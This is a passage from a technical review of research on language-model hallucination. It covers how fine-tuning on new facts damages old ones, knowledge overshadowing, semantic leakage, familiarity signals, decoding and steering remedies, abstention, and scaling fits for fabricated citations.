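Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven relations left out of fine-tuning, with a coefficient of −3.0, compared with −8.3 on the relations used in fine-tuning. For example, teaching the model where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at saying who founded a company. Dang and colleagues found a similar effect on a varied set of real Wikidata questions. Accuracy was 19.9% after fine-tuning on known people and between 14.3% and 17.9% when one attribute came from unknown people. It fell most after training on the unknown people's universities.

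So the harm reaches questions barely related to the new facts, though it is clearly weaker there. Neither study checked whether the wrong answers contained anything from the new facts, so the drop in accuracy could also come from a general tendency to guess.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, describe a mechanism by which answers from one field could intrude on questions about another. They built a small associative memory in which every cue combines a part that all subjects share with a part of its own:

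$$u_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the shared part, $e_i$ is the part specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the cue is shared. The old facts formed two groups, A and B, with answers from different halves of the vocabulary. The researchers then trained the memory on new facts whose answers all came from B's half. Each new fact shifted probability toward that half. Because every cue contains $\mu$, the shift also applied to the old facts, and recall of group A collapsed even though none of its facts closely resembled the new ones.

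Suppose a model is asked a question about law and, using made-up numbers, scores the right answer 5, the best wrong legal answer 3 and the best chemistry answer 2. If training on chemistry raises the score of every chemistry answer by 4, the best one now scores 6 and the model picks it. The right answer still scores higher than every other legal answer, and the model would pick it again if the increase were removed.

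In the experiment, the shift did mostly disappear. Transformers have normalisation layers, which keep each vector at a fixed length, so a growing shared shift shrinks the part of the vector that identifies the subject. This eventually impairs recall of the new facts too, and training then reverses most of the shift. Recall of group A partly recovered, although the model never saw those facts again, then declined slowly as changes to individual facts accumulated. A transformer trained on invented biographies showed the same collapse, recovery and decline. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the small memory showed only the slow decline.

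This qualifies Kaplan and colleagues' finding that random identifiers are harmless. They spread their new facts evenly over the countries, and the old answers were also countries, so any common push toward particular answers would largely have cancelled out. Fine-tuning on one field is unlikely to be so balanced. Questions about chemistry have mostly chemical answers, so training on them could push unrelated answers toward chemistry, even where no two subjects have similar names. But Palit and colleagues divided a vocabulary into arbitrary halves and did not test real fields. If their mechanism also applies to real fields, the worst of the damage between them might be temporary.

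### Hidden facts and erased ones

A model that gives a wrong answer after fine-tuning may therefore still store the old fact. Palit and colleagues found that even when recall was at its lowest, the model still ranked the right answer to most facts in group A first among the answers in their own half. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

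Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, saw a similar gap between what a model produces and what it retains. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt for orders of magnitude longer. Halving the learning rate widened the gap, doubling the time until a rule disappeared from the output but roughly quadrupling the time until the model lost its internal representation of the rule. A model trained on text in two languages and fine-tuned on one showed an analogous gap. The fine-tuning taught no new rules and the models made no false statements about the world, so these experiments are stronger evidence about what a model retains than about hallucination.

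The user gets the same false answer whether fine-tuning has hidden a fact or erased it. But a hidden fact may need only a small correction, while an erased one has to be learned again.

### Keeping the old facts

The simplest way to avoid this damage is to leave unneeded new facts out of the training set. Many developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions or adopt a format, and any unfamiliar facts in their training data are incidental. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing the unknown examples prevented most of the decline over long training and did not reduce performance at the best stopping point. Stopping early also worked, but if a training set covers many tasks, the best stopping point may differ for each.

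They also tried relabelling the unknown examples with the answer "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Longer training did not lower its accuracy on the questions it answered. With the original labels, the model answered every question and got 43% right and 57% wrong. Relabelling reduced the correct answers to 36% of all questions and the wrong answers to 22%, so it removed more than half of the false answers but also some true ones.

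Kaplan and colleagues compared other methods on their mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts:

| Training method | Old facts correct | New facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Attention weights only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Weight decay (pulls all weights toward zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Larger penalty on weights important to known facts | 82.6% | 94.8% |
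| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Training only the attention weights protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones, though it still learned the question format. Across the parts of the network that the researchers trained separately, old facts were damaged more when the model learned more new ones. They report that in the models with 7 and 8 billion weights, training all the attention weights was no longer restrictive enough, and they had to train just one attention matrix to get the same protection.

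LoRA and the weight penalties let the model learn the new facts but recovered little of the lost accuracy on old ones. At its most protective strength, the penalty on important weights raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones. Such penalties limit how far the weights move without regard to which old facts the movement would damage.

Self-distillation comes closest to giving both. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy. They then trained the model on the full mixture with an extra penalty for any difference between its output probabilities and those of the frozen copy:

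$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

With $\lambda=1$, old facts lost only about 2 points from their peak. In the experiment with 10,000 realistic place names, the penalty also stopped the model's vectors for old places from drifting beyond the initial 5%. Penalizing only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked just as well in that experiment, while penalizing 76 random tokens did nothing. The penalty evidently needs to preserve the ranking among plausible answers, where one country can become more probable than another. A larger $\lambda$ protected old facts better but slowed the learning of new ones.

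The problem was smaller on more realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. Accuracy on old facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Ordinary training left accuracy 2.6 points below its starting level, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions. The model followed instructions about equally well after ordinary training and self-distillation, and slightly worse after attention-only training.

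Dang and colleagues instead repaired the damage afterwards with KnownPatch, a method that places a small number of known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the examples, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even at 5%, placing them at the end worked much better than mixing the same examples in throughout training. The method also helped with attributes that the added examples didn't cover, which suggests that it restored the model's attention to names and didn't merely refresh particular facts. These results cover old facts and don't show how many new ones survive the final stage.

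### Changing fewer weights

Another remedy is to update only weights that the old facts rarely use. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried this on a model with 1.3 billion weights after replacing one of its feed-forward layers with a memory of a million slots. The model reads only a few of these slots for each token.

Confining training to the slots in use was not enough to prevent forgetting, because some of them also serve grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore scored each slot by how often the new text used it, discounted by how often ordinary pre-training text did:

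$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch of new text uses slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of background batches (1,000), and $b(i)$ is the number of background batches that used the slot. If the new text uses two slots equally often, but 3 background batches used the first and 900 used the second, the first scores about 50 times as high. The researchers updated only the 500 highest-scoring slots and left the rest of the model unchanged.

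In one experiment, researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its NaturalQuestions score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. The training procedure explains part of this gap, since the sparse method used plain gradient descent and the others used AdamW, an adaptive optimiser. With plain gradient descent, LoRA forgot less but also learned less. Its best run scored 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for sparse updates. On NaturalQuestions, that run scored 0.09, compared with 0.14 for a barely altered model.

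LoRA did far worse in Lin and colleagues' experiment than in Kaplan and colleagues' comparison, probably because each of Lin and colleagues' training batches contained only paraphrases of a single new fact. Half of Kaplan and colleagues' training examples were facts that the model already knew.

Sparse updates fit the interference explanation well, because they reduce forgetting by avoiding weights that other knowledge uses. They don't require anyone to label fields. A slot that serves both chemistry and law counts as shared because the background text uses it often. The original method needs a model built with memory layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to existing models and also reports little forgetting. In its tests, full fine-tuning severely damaged the models' performance on school mathematics problems.

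## How does one fact displace another in an answer, and can decoding prevent it?

Fine-tuning damages old facts by changing the weights. Even without any change to its weights, a model can answer wrongly when it has stored the right fact but gives a higher probability to something else it learned. A different way of turning its probabilities into text might then recover the right answer without further training.

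### Overshadowing

A language model answered "Kim Jong Un", the country's leader, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute this to "North Korea" outweighing "singer" in the prompt. They use the term overshadowing for cases where a more common fact replaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording.

To measure it, they consider two groups of statements that share a run of words, $X$. In the commoner group, $X$ and some distinguishing words $x_a$ lead to the answer $Y_a$. In the rarer group, $X$ and other distinguishing words $x_b$ lead to $Y_b$. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains $X$ and $x_b$ but the model still answers $Y_a$. The relative hallucination rate compares how often the model gives $Y_a$ when it is wrong with how often it gives $Y_a$ when it is right:

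$$R=\frac{\mathrm{HR}}{\mathrm{RR}}=\frac{p(Y_a\mid X,x_b)}{p(Y_a\mid X,x_a)}$$

HR is the hallucination rate and RR is the recall rate. Suppose a model answers "Dubai" for 90% of events in Dubai and 45% of events in Istanbul. Then $R$ is 0.5. If $R$ were 1, the event's description would not affect how often the model answered "Dubai".

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens, so the training text contained no falsehoods to copy. They varied one quantity at a time. Relative popularity, $P$, is the number of commoner statements for each rarer one, and it ranged from 2:1 to 100:1. Relative length, $L$, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one word of seven distinguishes the prompt, so $L$ is 7. Model size, $S$, started at 160 million weights. Each time, $R$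 rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the quantity:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 therefore raises $R$ as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The lines must eventually flatten, because HR can't exceed 1. The researchers also fine-tuned models on invented facts in ordinary English, and the lines fitted to random tokens predicted $R$ for these models with an average error of 8.0%.

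This comes closer than most studies to a direct test of interference, because the researchers varied the number of competing statements and measured the effect on answers about the rarer fact. A shortage of storage is an unlikely cause, since larger models showed more overshadowing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise more readily from common patterns. Their finding seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models learned rarer facts than smaller ones did, although Gu and colleagues used far more training text, most of it real.

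$R$ doesn't show whether the model had stored the rarer fact. In one of the 5:1 sets, five events have the answer "Dubai" and one has "Istanbul". A model that had learned only that the answer to such questions is usually "Dubai" would make the same mistake as one that had stored "Istanbul" and failed to recall it.

Overshadowing depends on shared wording, whether or not the facts come from the same field. Answering a question about music with Kim Jong Un, a political figure, looks like contamination across fields, but other errors stay within one field. DeepSeek-V3 credited a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title to Kaplan, an author of a better-known paper on scaling laws. When asked for a very famous African machine learning researcher, a Qwen model answered with Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian.

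### When the model knows both facts

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether newer models have the facts they fail to use. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In their example, the description fits both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, but the physicist did not formulate special relativity, so the answer is Fermi. A model can still answer Einstein, because the strong link between Einstein and relativity can override the "not". Hu and colleagues also asked each model separately about the two facts it needed to decide.

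| Model | Errors, less reasoning | Errors, more reasoning | Errors despite knowing both facts, less reasoning | Errors despite knowing both facts, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55.1% of errors | 45.3% of errors |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 60.7% of errors | 36.3% of errors |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 57.6% of errors | 53.0% of errors |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78.1% of errors | 80.4% of errors |

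At most 5.5% of any model's errors occurred because it knew neither fact. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could evidently compare the facts when given them, but often failed to apply the deciding fact from memory. More reasoning before the answer greatly helped Claude and DeepSeek but barely helped the other two. Gemini's low error rate may understate how often it makes such errors, because it helped write the questions.

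In all eight settings, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple reading of the overshadowing law predicts. With less reasoning, Claude erred on 17.4% of the questions where the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.2% of the rest. This doesn't refute the law, because Hu and colleagues measured fame by the traffic, length and links of a person's Wikipedia page, while $P$ counts competing statements with the same wording. But fame is a poor guide to which facts will be displaced. Hu and colleagues suspect that particular associations, such as that between a scientist and an award, matter more. They also chose pairs with similar profiles, so the errors are weak evidence about confusion between distant fields.

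### Irrelevant words in the prompt

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) used short prompts to test whether irrelevant details influence a model's answers. GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". It also said that a man who likes koalas likes eating eucalyptus leaves, and GPT-3.5 chose "Ring of Fire" as a firefighter's favourite song. The researchers call this influence semantic leakage.

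Each of the 109 prompts had a control that left out the irrelevant word, such as "His favorite food is". The leak rate is the percentage of pairs in which the prompt's completion was closer in meaning to that word than the control's was, with ties counting as half. A model without leakage would score about 50%. All 13 GPT and Llama models scored higher, between 61% and 86% depending on the model and the similarity measure. Llama models tuned to follow instructions leaked more than their base models.

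Leakage occurs even when a prompt describes two different people, so it doesn't depend on the model building a profile of one person, in which a taste for yellow might be evidence about a career. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested nine models with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same man. Some of this leakage could still be a sensible guess about the text, since people who put two sentences together usually mean them to be connected.

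Chen and colleagues found the same effect in guesses about gender. When a sentence said only that someone passed or encountered something stereotypically female, such as a cosmetics store, the models guessed that the person was female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for neutral sentences. Averaged over all the stereotyped concepts, passing by shifted the guesses 73% as much as shopping or taking part did.

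Larger models may be more prone to leakage. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) started from the hypothesis that small models might not capture the associations behind it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), which extends the test to words a model is told to hide, reports that the 2025 study found more leakage in larger models.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that one subject can influence what a model writes about another, because the researchers added the unrelated word and measured the change. But they show odd completions and unjustified guesses, not factual errors. For example, "eucalyptus leaves" can't be marked wrong as Michael's favourite food, because there is no known right answer.

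The same influence may be too weak to change most factual answers. In a made-up example, a model scores "pizza" 3.0 and "eucalyptus leaves" 2.5 as a favourite food, and the word "koalas" adds 1.0 to the leaves, which is enough to change the completion. If the model scores "Paris" 9 as the capital of France and its nearest rival 4, adding 1.0 to the rival would not change the answer. Facts that a model recalls by a narrow margin would be more vulnerable, and Gonen and colleagues suggest that leakage could cause errors through overshadowing. A proper test would put a sentence about chemistry before legal questions with known answers, then count how many of the new mistakes came from chemistry. This test would cover only part of Li's claim, because he expects fields to contaminate each other even when the prompt contains no word from another field.

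### Familiar names, missing facts

When a model knows nothing about a person, its best answer is a refusal. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signals inside a model that determine whether it refuses or guesses. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the model's vectors that were active almost only for known names, and others that were active almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name direction, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name one.

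When the researchers added the unknown-name direction to the smaller chat model's vectors, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known player. Adding the known-name direction made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-name direction also weakened later layers' attention to the name, which interrupted the step in which attention extracts an attribute.

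Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model declines to answer by default, and features that respond to known subjects switch that default off. According to VentureBeat's report on the research, the mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, so the model guesses instead of declining. This would explain why a model can give wrong answers about a celebrity but decline to answer questions about someone it doesn't recognise.

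An unknown name might activate the familiar-name features because it closely resembles a known name, which would make the misfire a form of interference. Zucchet and colleagues' models started giving specific answers about unfamiliar people once they had learned facts about individuals. But none of these studies tested whether resemblance was the cause by training a model with and without the similar name.

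A model can be large enough to recognise a name but too small to recall facts about it reliably. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, examined four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. From the activity inside each model before it began to answer, he could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest. But when he asked each model five times about each of 42 famous athletes, the number it described correctly every time rose from 0 in the smallest model to 2, 10 and then 19 in the largest. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models refused only twice.

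### Lower temperature

Lowering the temperature removes errors that come from sampling an unlikely token, but it doesn't change the candidates' ranking and makes an overshadowed answer even less likely. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 45% and its only competitor has 55%. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to 40%, and greedy decoding never produces it. Greedy decoding would always produce the right answer if the two probabilities were swapped.

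In Gonen and colleagues' tests, Llama models generally leaked more at lower temperatures and leaked most with greedy decoding. GPT models showed no clear trend. The tests didn't measure factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested newer models at three temperatures but averaged the results, so their study doesn't show whether newer models follow the same pattern.

Taking several samples and keeping the most consistent answer has the same weakness, because a strong association produces the same wrong answer repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on two models from 2023, and it scored below greedy decoding in 9 of 14 comparisons. When the model never stored the fact, temperature only affects how varied its guesses are.

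### Contrasting two layers

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers), which Chuang and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares the model's final probabilities with those computed from an earlier layer. It favours tokens that gained probability in between:

$$\text{score}(y)=\log p_{\text{final}}(y)-\log p_{\text{early}}(y)$$

The idea is that general associations appear in earlier layers and specific facts in later ones. That fits Geva and colleagues' finding that attention extracts the right attribute in the upper layers. If a popular answer is already strong in the earlier layer and the right one emerges only near the end, the subtraction can rank the right one first, but it can't recover a fact that no layer contributes.

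Zhang and colleagues compared DoLa with greedy decoding on Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b. DoLa scored 11 to 13 points higher on questions about facts the models had recently learned. On other tests it mostly gained 5 points or less, and in one case it scored slightly lower.

### Contrasting two prompts

Zhang and colleagues' own method, CoDA, looks for the overshadowed word directly. It hides one token of the prompt at a time and checks how far the model's probabilities depend on it. Once it finds a token with too little influence, it subtracts the prediction made without that token:

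$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X')$$

Here $X$ is the full prompt and $X'$ is the prompt with the token hidden. Suppose that, for the North Korean question, the model gives Kim Jong Un 40% and a real singer 20%, so greedy decoding would choose Kim. With "singer" hidden, Kim gets 60% and the singer 1%. Including the word reduces Kim's probability by a third and multiplies the singer's by 20, so the singer scores 3.0 and Kim −0.4.

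CoDA considers only tokens whose probability, given the full prompt, is at least 1% of the top candidate's. In this example the cutoff is 0.4%. If the model never learned the singer's name, the name's first token will probably fall below the cutoff, so CoDA can't choose it. CoDA would then promote some other name that the word "singer" made more likely, perhaps that of a South Korean singer. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

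| Test | Model | Greedy | DoLa | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a new ending (MemoTrap) | Llama | 28.8 | 32.5 | 41.9 |
| | Mistral | 31.3 | 34.9 | 42.5 |
| Passages with a changed name (NQ-Swap) | Llama | 8.5 | 13.8 | 26.8 |
| | Mistral | 12.6 | 15.9 | 27.7 |
| Dates of invented events (Overshadow) | Llama | 41.4 | 53.6 | 65.0 |
| | Mistral | 39.5 | 51.0 | 61.2 |
| Random tokens (Overshadow) | Llama | 20.8 | 31.8 | 46.8 |
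| | Mistral | 21.6 | 34.6 | 49.5 |

The paper's headline gains are 27.9 percentage points on Overshadow, 13.1 on MemoTrap and 18.3 on NQ-Swap, and each is the best result on that test. On the three parts of MemoTrap not shown in the table, CoDA gained 5.5 to 9.2 points.

Two of the tests have little to do with recalling stored facts. MemoTrap prompts the model to give a familiar proverb an unfamiliar ending, for example "actions speak louder than thoughts". NQ-Swap provides a passage in which the researchers have replaced the true answer with another name, and counts the replacement as correct. Higher scores on these tests mean the model follows the prompt more closely, even when the prompt is false.

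The Overshadow results are more relevant, because those answers had to come from the weights. CoDA added no knowledge, yet it gained 22 to 28 points, so the models must have retained some information about many of the facts they got wrong. The improvement shrank as relative popularity and length increased, which suggests that CoDA can recover less when overshadowing is strong.

These results don't show how much DoLa or CoDA would help a current model. Hu and colleagues' tests suggest that newer models still have stored facts to recover, and that longer reasoning already recovers some of them in Claude and DeepSeek. Step-by-step reasoning was less dependable in the older models, raising their NQ-Swap scores by 7 to 11 points but slightly lowering their scores on the dates of invented events.

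### Steering the familiarity signal

Steering changes the model's internal vectors while it writes. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a second study, Brzezinka averaged Gemma-4-12B's vectors for well-known athletes, subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones, and scaled the difference to a length of one. He then added this direction, $d$, at a single layer:

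$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,\mathrm{rms}(h)\,d$$

Here $h$ is the vector at that layer, $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ is the typical size of its entries, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push. Without steering, the model declined to answer about 24% of the well-known athletes and 73% of the unfamiliar ones. A strong push toward "unfamiliar" made it decline to answer about every well-known athlete. A weaker push toward "familiar" made it answer about everyone, and it wrote fluent biographies of people it had learned nothing about or who didn't exist. Pushes of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal and often garbled the text.

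Steering the model toward "familiar" could make it state a stored fact that it wrongly fails to state, but the refusal rates don't show whether the extra answers about famous athletes were right. The same steering causes hallucinations about people the model doesn't know, so applying it equally to every answer reduces one kind of error while increasing another. The "familiar" direction also carries no information about anyone's sport or birthplace, so it can't supply a missing fact.

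Brzezinka's result in Gemma-4-12B confirms what Ferrando and colleagues found in the older Gemma 2. The evidence is still narrow, since his test covered one model and 42 athletes in each group. He couldn't test the effect on refusals in the other three model families he studied, because those models never refused. The largest model in each family gave 1,600 answers without a refusal, although its internal activity distinguished real names from invented ones fairly well.

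### Declining to answer

Abstention can prevent a false statement about a fact the model lacks, provided something indicates which answers to withhold, but it can't recover a fact, stored or not. Brzezinka compared several indicators on questions about Polish people and places, many of them obscure. One was a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity before the model answers to estimate whether the name is real. Another, semantic entropy, groups five sampled answers by meaning and measures how much they disagree.

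To score an indicator, he ranked the questions by it and let the model answer only those above a cutoff. The table gives the error rate averaged over all possible cutoffs.

| Model | Answering everything | Familiarity probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 84.1% | 70.1% | 69.7% |
| PLLuM-12B | 92.2% | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |

Both indicators reduced errors, but most of the remaining answers were still wrong because the models had learned so little about these subjects. The probe needs only one pass through the model, before the model generates any text, while semantic entropy needs five complete answers. The table leaves out Gemma because the judge usually counted its refusals as correct. About 90% of the answers Gemma did give were wrong, and no indicator usefully separated the right ones from the rest.

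Gemma's own refusals also varied with the type of question. It declined 52% to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a learned tendency to decline biographical questions, in addition to any ability the model has to detect gaps in its knowledge. How often a model declines to answer also depends on its training, and common scoring rules reward guessing.

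Abstention works worst on overshadowed facts, because the model usually gives the wrong answer with confidence. Hu and colleagues tested whether methods based on the model's uncertainty could detect Llama-3.1-8B's errors on their questions about scientists. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, these methods picked out the wrong one only 53% to 58% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. Semantic entropy, which had worked fairly well on the Polish questions, scored 53%. A checker that could read both scientists' full profiles scored 99%, but the profiles contained the missing evidence. Where limited storage causes the error, Guo and Li's theorem also rules out a cutoff that removes every accepted falsehood and keeps the facts.

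## How much hallucination does shared storage explain?

The overshadowing experiments used questions that researchers designed to cause confusion. They show that one fact can displace another, but not how many of a model's everyday errors arise that way. To estimate that share, researchers would need to examine ordinary requests and compare interference with other causes that could produce the same errors.

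### References on 24 topics

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics formed six groups, each running from broad to narrow. One group, for example, was education, girls' education, school dropout, and school dropout prevention in rural areas. The models produced 8,913 references.

An automated service, SourceVerify, searched for each reference in scholarly catalogues and compared the title, authors, year, journal and identifier. A matching detail raised the score, a contradicted one lowered it, and one it couldn't confirm counted as zero. A reference with the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year and no identifier would score 0.6. Another language model judged whether the reference suited the topic, and the researchers multiplied the two scores. The resulting "quality"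 score runs from 0 to 1 but does not measure the share of references that exist.

Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it. His four co-authors ran the comparison with human judgement and excluded his ratings. SourceVerify agreed with the human reviewers in 94.4% of 301 ratings. In all 17 disagreements, it had failed to confirm a real paper, and it never accepted a fabricated one. Any remaining bias would therefore probably make the models look slightly worse than they are.

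For 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion weights, Smith and colleagues fitted this formula:

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$P$ is the number of weights, and $S$ is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications, used as a proxy for how much the training text covers the topic. The paper doesn't state the unit of $P$, but it has to be billions. If $P$ counted single weights, a model with 1 billion weights would score almost 1 on every topic, but the actual model of that size averaged 0.08.

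For a model with 405 billion weights and the topic of climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, the first term is $1.48\times2.61=3.86$ and the second is $0.46\times6.09=2.80$. Subtracting 5.19 from their sum leaves 1.47, and $\sigma(1.47)$ is 0.81. The same calculation for a smaller model and a rarer topic gives the other values in the table.

| Weights | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
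|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |

In this formula, doubling a model's size helps as much as choosing a topic with about nine times as many publications.

Size and topic together explain 60% of the variance in the scores, and size alone explains 42%. The 60% figure measures how well size and topic predict the scores, whatever causes the errors, so it is not a share of hallucinations. Much also depends on training. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 8B only 0.05, although the formula treats models of the same size alike.

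The formula also can't be relied on far outside the range it was fitted to. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion weights, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are around a hundred times the size of the largest dense model they tested.

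### Why the fit does not prove interference

The formula comes from a theory much like the linear associative memory. In this theory, a model recalls a fact if the fact's signal exceeds the noise from overlapping facts. The signal grows with the fact's frequency in the training text, and the noise shrinks as the model grows, so larger models should recall rarer facts.

One check of the theory used citation counts, because a much-cited paper appears in more texts. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-weight base model. Across ten dense models, the larger ones generally recalled less-cited papers, as the theory predicts.

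Crowding out also predicts that recall improves with model size and with how often a fact appears in training, and larger models did learn rarer facts in Gu and colleagues' experiments. In that account, a small model gets obscure references wrong because it never stored them, not because noise drowned out a stored signal. Since both accounts predict the same pattern, a curve fitted to recall scores can't distinguish them. Smith and colleagues present the S-shaped curve as motivated by their theory, not derived from it.

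The task is also easier on topics with more publications. Suppose a model had stored a random 1% of the papers on every topic. It would have about 12,000 papers on climate change, more than enough to list ten, and probably none on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Its scores would rise with $S$ even if every paper were equally frequent in the training text and no two papers interfered with each other.

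The study is observational, as its authors acknowledge. They couldn't change how often a topic appeared in training while holding the model's size fixed, and they had no access to any model's training text. They also tested only scholarly references, so the findings may not apply to dates, quantities or everyday facts.

The smallest models had learned what a reference looks like and filled the slots with common material. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B drew the first authors of 236 references from 62 surnames, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. Repeating a common surname across fields is hardly cross-domain contamination, because no particular fact from one field has altered an answer in another.

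### Larger models can recall more and overshadow more

This study and Zhang and colleagues' law measure different things, though they seem to contradict each other because overshadowing increased with model size in the experiments behind the law. Quality measures how much of a model's output is correct. The relative hallucination rate, $R$, compares overshadowing errors with correct recall of the more common fact.

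Here is a made-up example of how both can rise. A small model asked about a rarer fact is right 10% of the time, gives the more common rival's answer 30% of the time and writes something unrelated 60% of the time. It recalls the more common fact 60% of the time, so $R$ is $0.30/0.60=0.5$. A large model is right 40% of the time, gives the rival's answer 54% of the time and is otherwise wrong 6% of the time. It recalls the more common fact 90% of the time, so $R$ is $0.54/0.90=0.6$. The large model gets four times as many of the rarer facts right, but nearly all its errors are overshadowing.

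The requests also differed. A model asked for any ten papers on a topic can list those it recalls most reliably, whereas each of Zhang and colleagues' prompts required one particular rare answer that had a more common competitor. No study has measured both quantities on the same models and facts, so this way of reconciling the findings is plausible but untested.

### Facts missing from the training text

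A model with perfect, unlimited memory would still be asked about things it had never read. Kalai and colleagues build their minimum error rate on this. They call a question a singleton if its answer occurs exactly once in the training examples, and they write $\mathrm{sr}$ for the number of singletons divided by the number of examples, $N$. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they proved that any training method will, with at least 99% probability, produce a model whose error rate satisfies

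$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

$E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures how much the model's confidence differs from the frequencies in the text.

With $\mathrm{sr}=0.2$, 100 million examples and $\delta$ near zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. With only a million examples, larger correction terms lower it to about 8%. The minimum therefore approaches the familiar figure of one-fifth only for very large bodies of text.

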